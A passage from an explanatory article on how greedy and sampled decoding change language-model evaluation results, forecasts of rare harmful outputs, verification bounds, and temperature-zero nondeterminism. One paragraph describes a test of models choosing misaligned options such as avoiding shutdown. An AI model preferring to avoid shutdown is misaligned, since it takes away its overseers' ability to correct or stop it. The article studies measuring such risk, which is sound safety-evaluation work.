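| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | Llama-3-8B | 26.8 | 29.2 |

The first greedy score would overstate the success rate of a product that samples at temperature 1 by a factor of almost two. The gaps were smaller on tests with short or multiple-choice answers, which Song and colleagues attribute to the limited range of possible answers. A program is more fragile because one badly chosen token can break it. These models are now old, so the direction of the differences is more informative than their size.

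The decoding method can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but lost by 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

A single correct answer can be misleading, as one arithmetic problem shows. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents will not enrol him again if the cost per class he attends exceeds $10. He must attend at least six, so he can miss at most four. Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was 4, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Even the greedy answer seems to have been lucky, because the model calculated a price of $6 per class and then subtracted this 6 from 10, an invalid step that happens to give the right number.

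### From one query to a large deployment

A developer who knows the probability of a harmful answer for each query can calculate the risk for a whole deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability for query i its elicitation probability, pᵢ. With one sampled answer per query, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

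If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

The calculation is difficult in practice because a few unusual queries often carry most of the risk, and a small test may not include them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test. They use the observation that, among the riskiest queries, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. In base 10, −log p has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its earlier value. It should then be about 2.7 among 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and about 1.8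 among 100,000, a probability of 1.7%.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a developer about a risk that the test did not reveal, but too imprecise to show that a strict limit is met. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and its results depend heavily on the ten queries it extrapolates from. The largest deployments in the experiments were about a thousand times the size of the tests, which is still far smaller than the billions of queries that large services handle.

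Greedy outputs can't supply the probabilities for this forecast, but sampling is not always necessary. For one specific harmful text, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the text's tokens, which takes a single pass through the network. The result excludes every other wording of the same content, so estimating the probability of any harmful answer usually requires many samples per query.

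Jones and colleagues also used the greedy choice in one of their measures. They gave models multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as avoiding a shutdown, and one acceptable option. The measure counted a misaligned action only if its probability exceeded 0.5, which makes it the greedy choice. This suits a system that always takes the more likely option. A system that samples would choose a misaligned option with a probability of 49% almost half the time, but the measure would not count this as a failure.

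### Calculating the probability of an answer

Model checking can give bounds that sampling cannot, at least for short outputs. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb's method for text generation leaves out improbable tokens and sends their probability to an end state, like the sink in the greedy chain. The probability it computes for reaching a harmful text is therefore a lower bound for a generator that keeps those tokens.

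Gross and colleagues used this approach to test whether models would reproduce the opening of the novel *Lolita*. They supplied the first few words and followed the most probable continuations for five tokens at temperature 1. At each step, they kept the most probable tokens until these had a total probability of 0.9, up to a maximum of five tokens. The probability of a close match was 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for Gemma-7B. If exactly 10% of the remaining probability was omitted at every step, the omitted continuations would have a total probability of 0.41, and the true value for Gemma-7B could be anywhere between 0.33 and 0.74. Likewise, a reported probability of zero would not rule out harmful text among the omitted continuations.

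*BEAVER* (2025) presents a method that computes lower and upper limits on the risk that a model's answer to a given prompt violates a given requirement. The method leaves the prompt open if the permitted risk lies between the two limits. The user can set a tolerance so that only answers below a certain probability remain unresolved, but many such answers can still add up to a substantial risk.

When a language model chooses actions instead of writing prose, a verifier can build a Markov chain as before. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* does this for five small open models with fixed random seeds. If the temperature is above zero, the seed fixes one random draw per prompt, so the verified policy may differ from the greedy one.

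On the frozen lake, four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of zero. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, as one would expect if it always answered "up" and slid back and forth along the top edge of the grid. Such an agent never falls in or reaches the goal. If sampling sometimes made it answer "down", it could leave the edge and reach the holes, and its probability of falling in would no longer be zero.

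### Temperature zero is not always repeatable

In theory, a model at temperature zero gives the same output every time. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that this setting made the generated programs more consistent but did not remove all variation. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a test in which two newer commercial models answered each prompt ten times at temperature zero. The rate of exact matches between runs was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

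Willison (2025) highlights an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, of why greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt. Servers process requests from several users in batches, and the batch size changes with demand. A different batch size can change the order of the calculations and therefore how the results are rounded. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can swap their ranks, and all the text after that point may change. The company published code that makes the calculations independent of the batch size.

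Running a prompt 100 times at temperature zero is therefore no substitute for sampling. Rounding can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is selected, but it will hardly ever select a token with a probability of 0.1% when another has 90%, whereas sampling selects such a token about once in 1,000 draws. Different outputs at temperature zero reflect only the near-ties, but an evaluator who sees several of them might conclude that the test has covered the model's randomness.

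*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies the effect at its source by comparing token probabilities instead of finished texts. It uses models that fit on a single graphics processor and describes this as the best case, because several devices would probably add further variation.

### What greedy tests can support

Greedy tests are still useful. They require far fewer answers than sampled tests. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a greedy test needs 164 answers, while the 128 samples per problem that Song and colleagues used require 20,992. Greedy tests are also more repeatable, which helps a developer check whether a software update has changed the model's behaviour, and they give everyone the same simple rule for comparing models. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that greedy decoding almost always ranked unlearning methods in the same order as sampling, even though the greedy scores understated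 the leakage. The reversal on Arena-Hard is a reason to confirm close results with samples.

If the deployed system also decodes greedily, a greedy test measures the deployed policy, apart from the variation in outputs that remains at temperature zero. If the system samples, it can still produce a harmful answer found by greedy decoding, just as a stochastic policy can still follow a verifier's counterexample. The probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is at least the product of the greedy answer's token probabilities. A harmless greedy answer gives no useful upper limit on the probability that sampling produces a harmful one.

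A good evaluation of a product that samples its answers could therefore start with a greedy run over all prompts to find obvious failures. For the prompts where a failure would matter most, the evaluator would then sample many answers at the deployed settings and report each prompt's failure rate with a confidence limit.

Readers can judge such results only if the report states the decoding settings. Official guidance on reporting evaluations is still developing. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST that was open for comment until March 31, 2026, noted that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the draft's practices are voluntary. A separate NIST report uses a statistical model to estimate how much different sources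 contribute to the variation in 22 language models' scores. Such an analysis would leave out the variation caused by sampling if it used one greedy answer per question.

A best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret test results. Evaluators therefore have to decide for themselves whether a greedy score is evidence of how a product that uses sampling will behave.

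At a minimum, a report should give the temperature, top-p and any other cut-off, the number of answers per prompt, and how the evaluator combined them into a score. The average and worst scores from the same 64 answers can lead to opposite conclusions. The report should also state the deployed product's settings. If customers can choose the temperature, the developer should either test the whole permitted range or state which settings the results cover.
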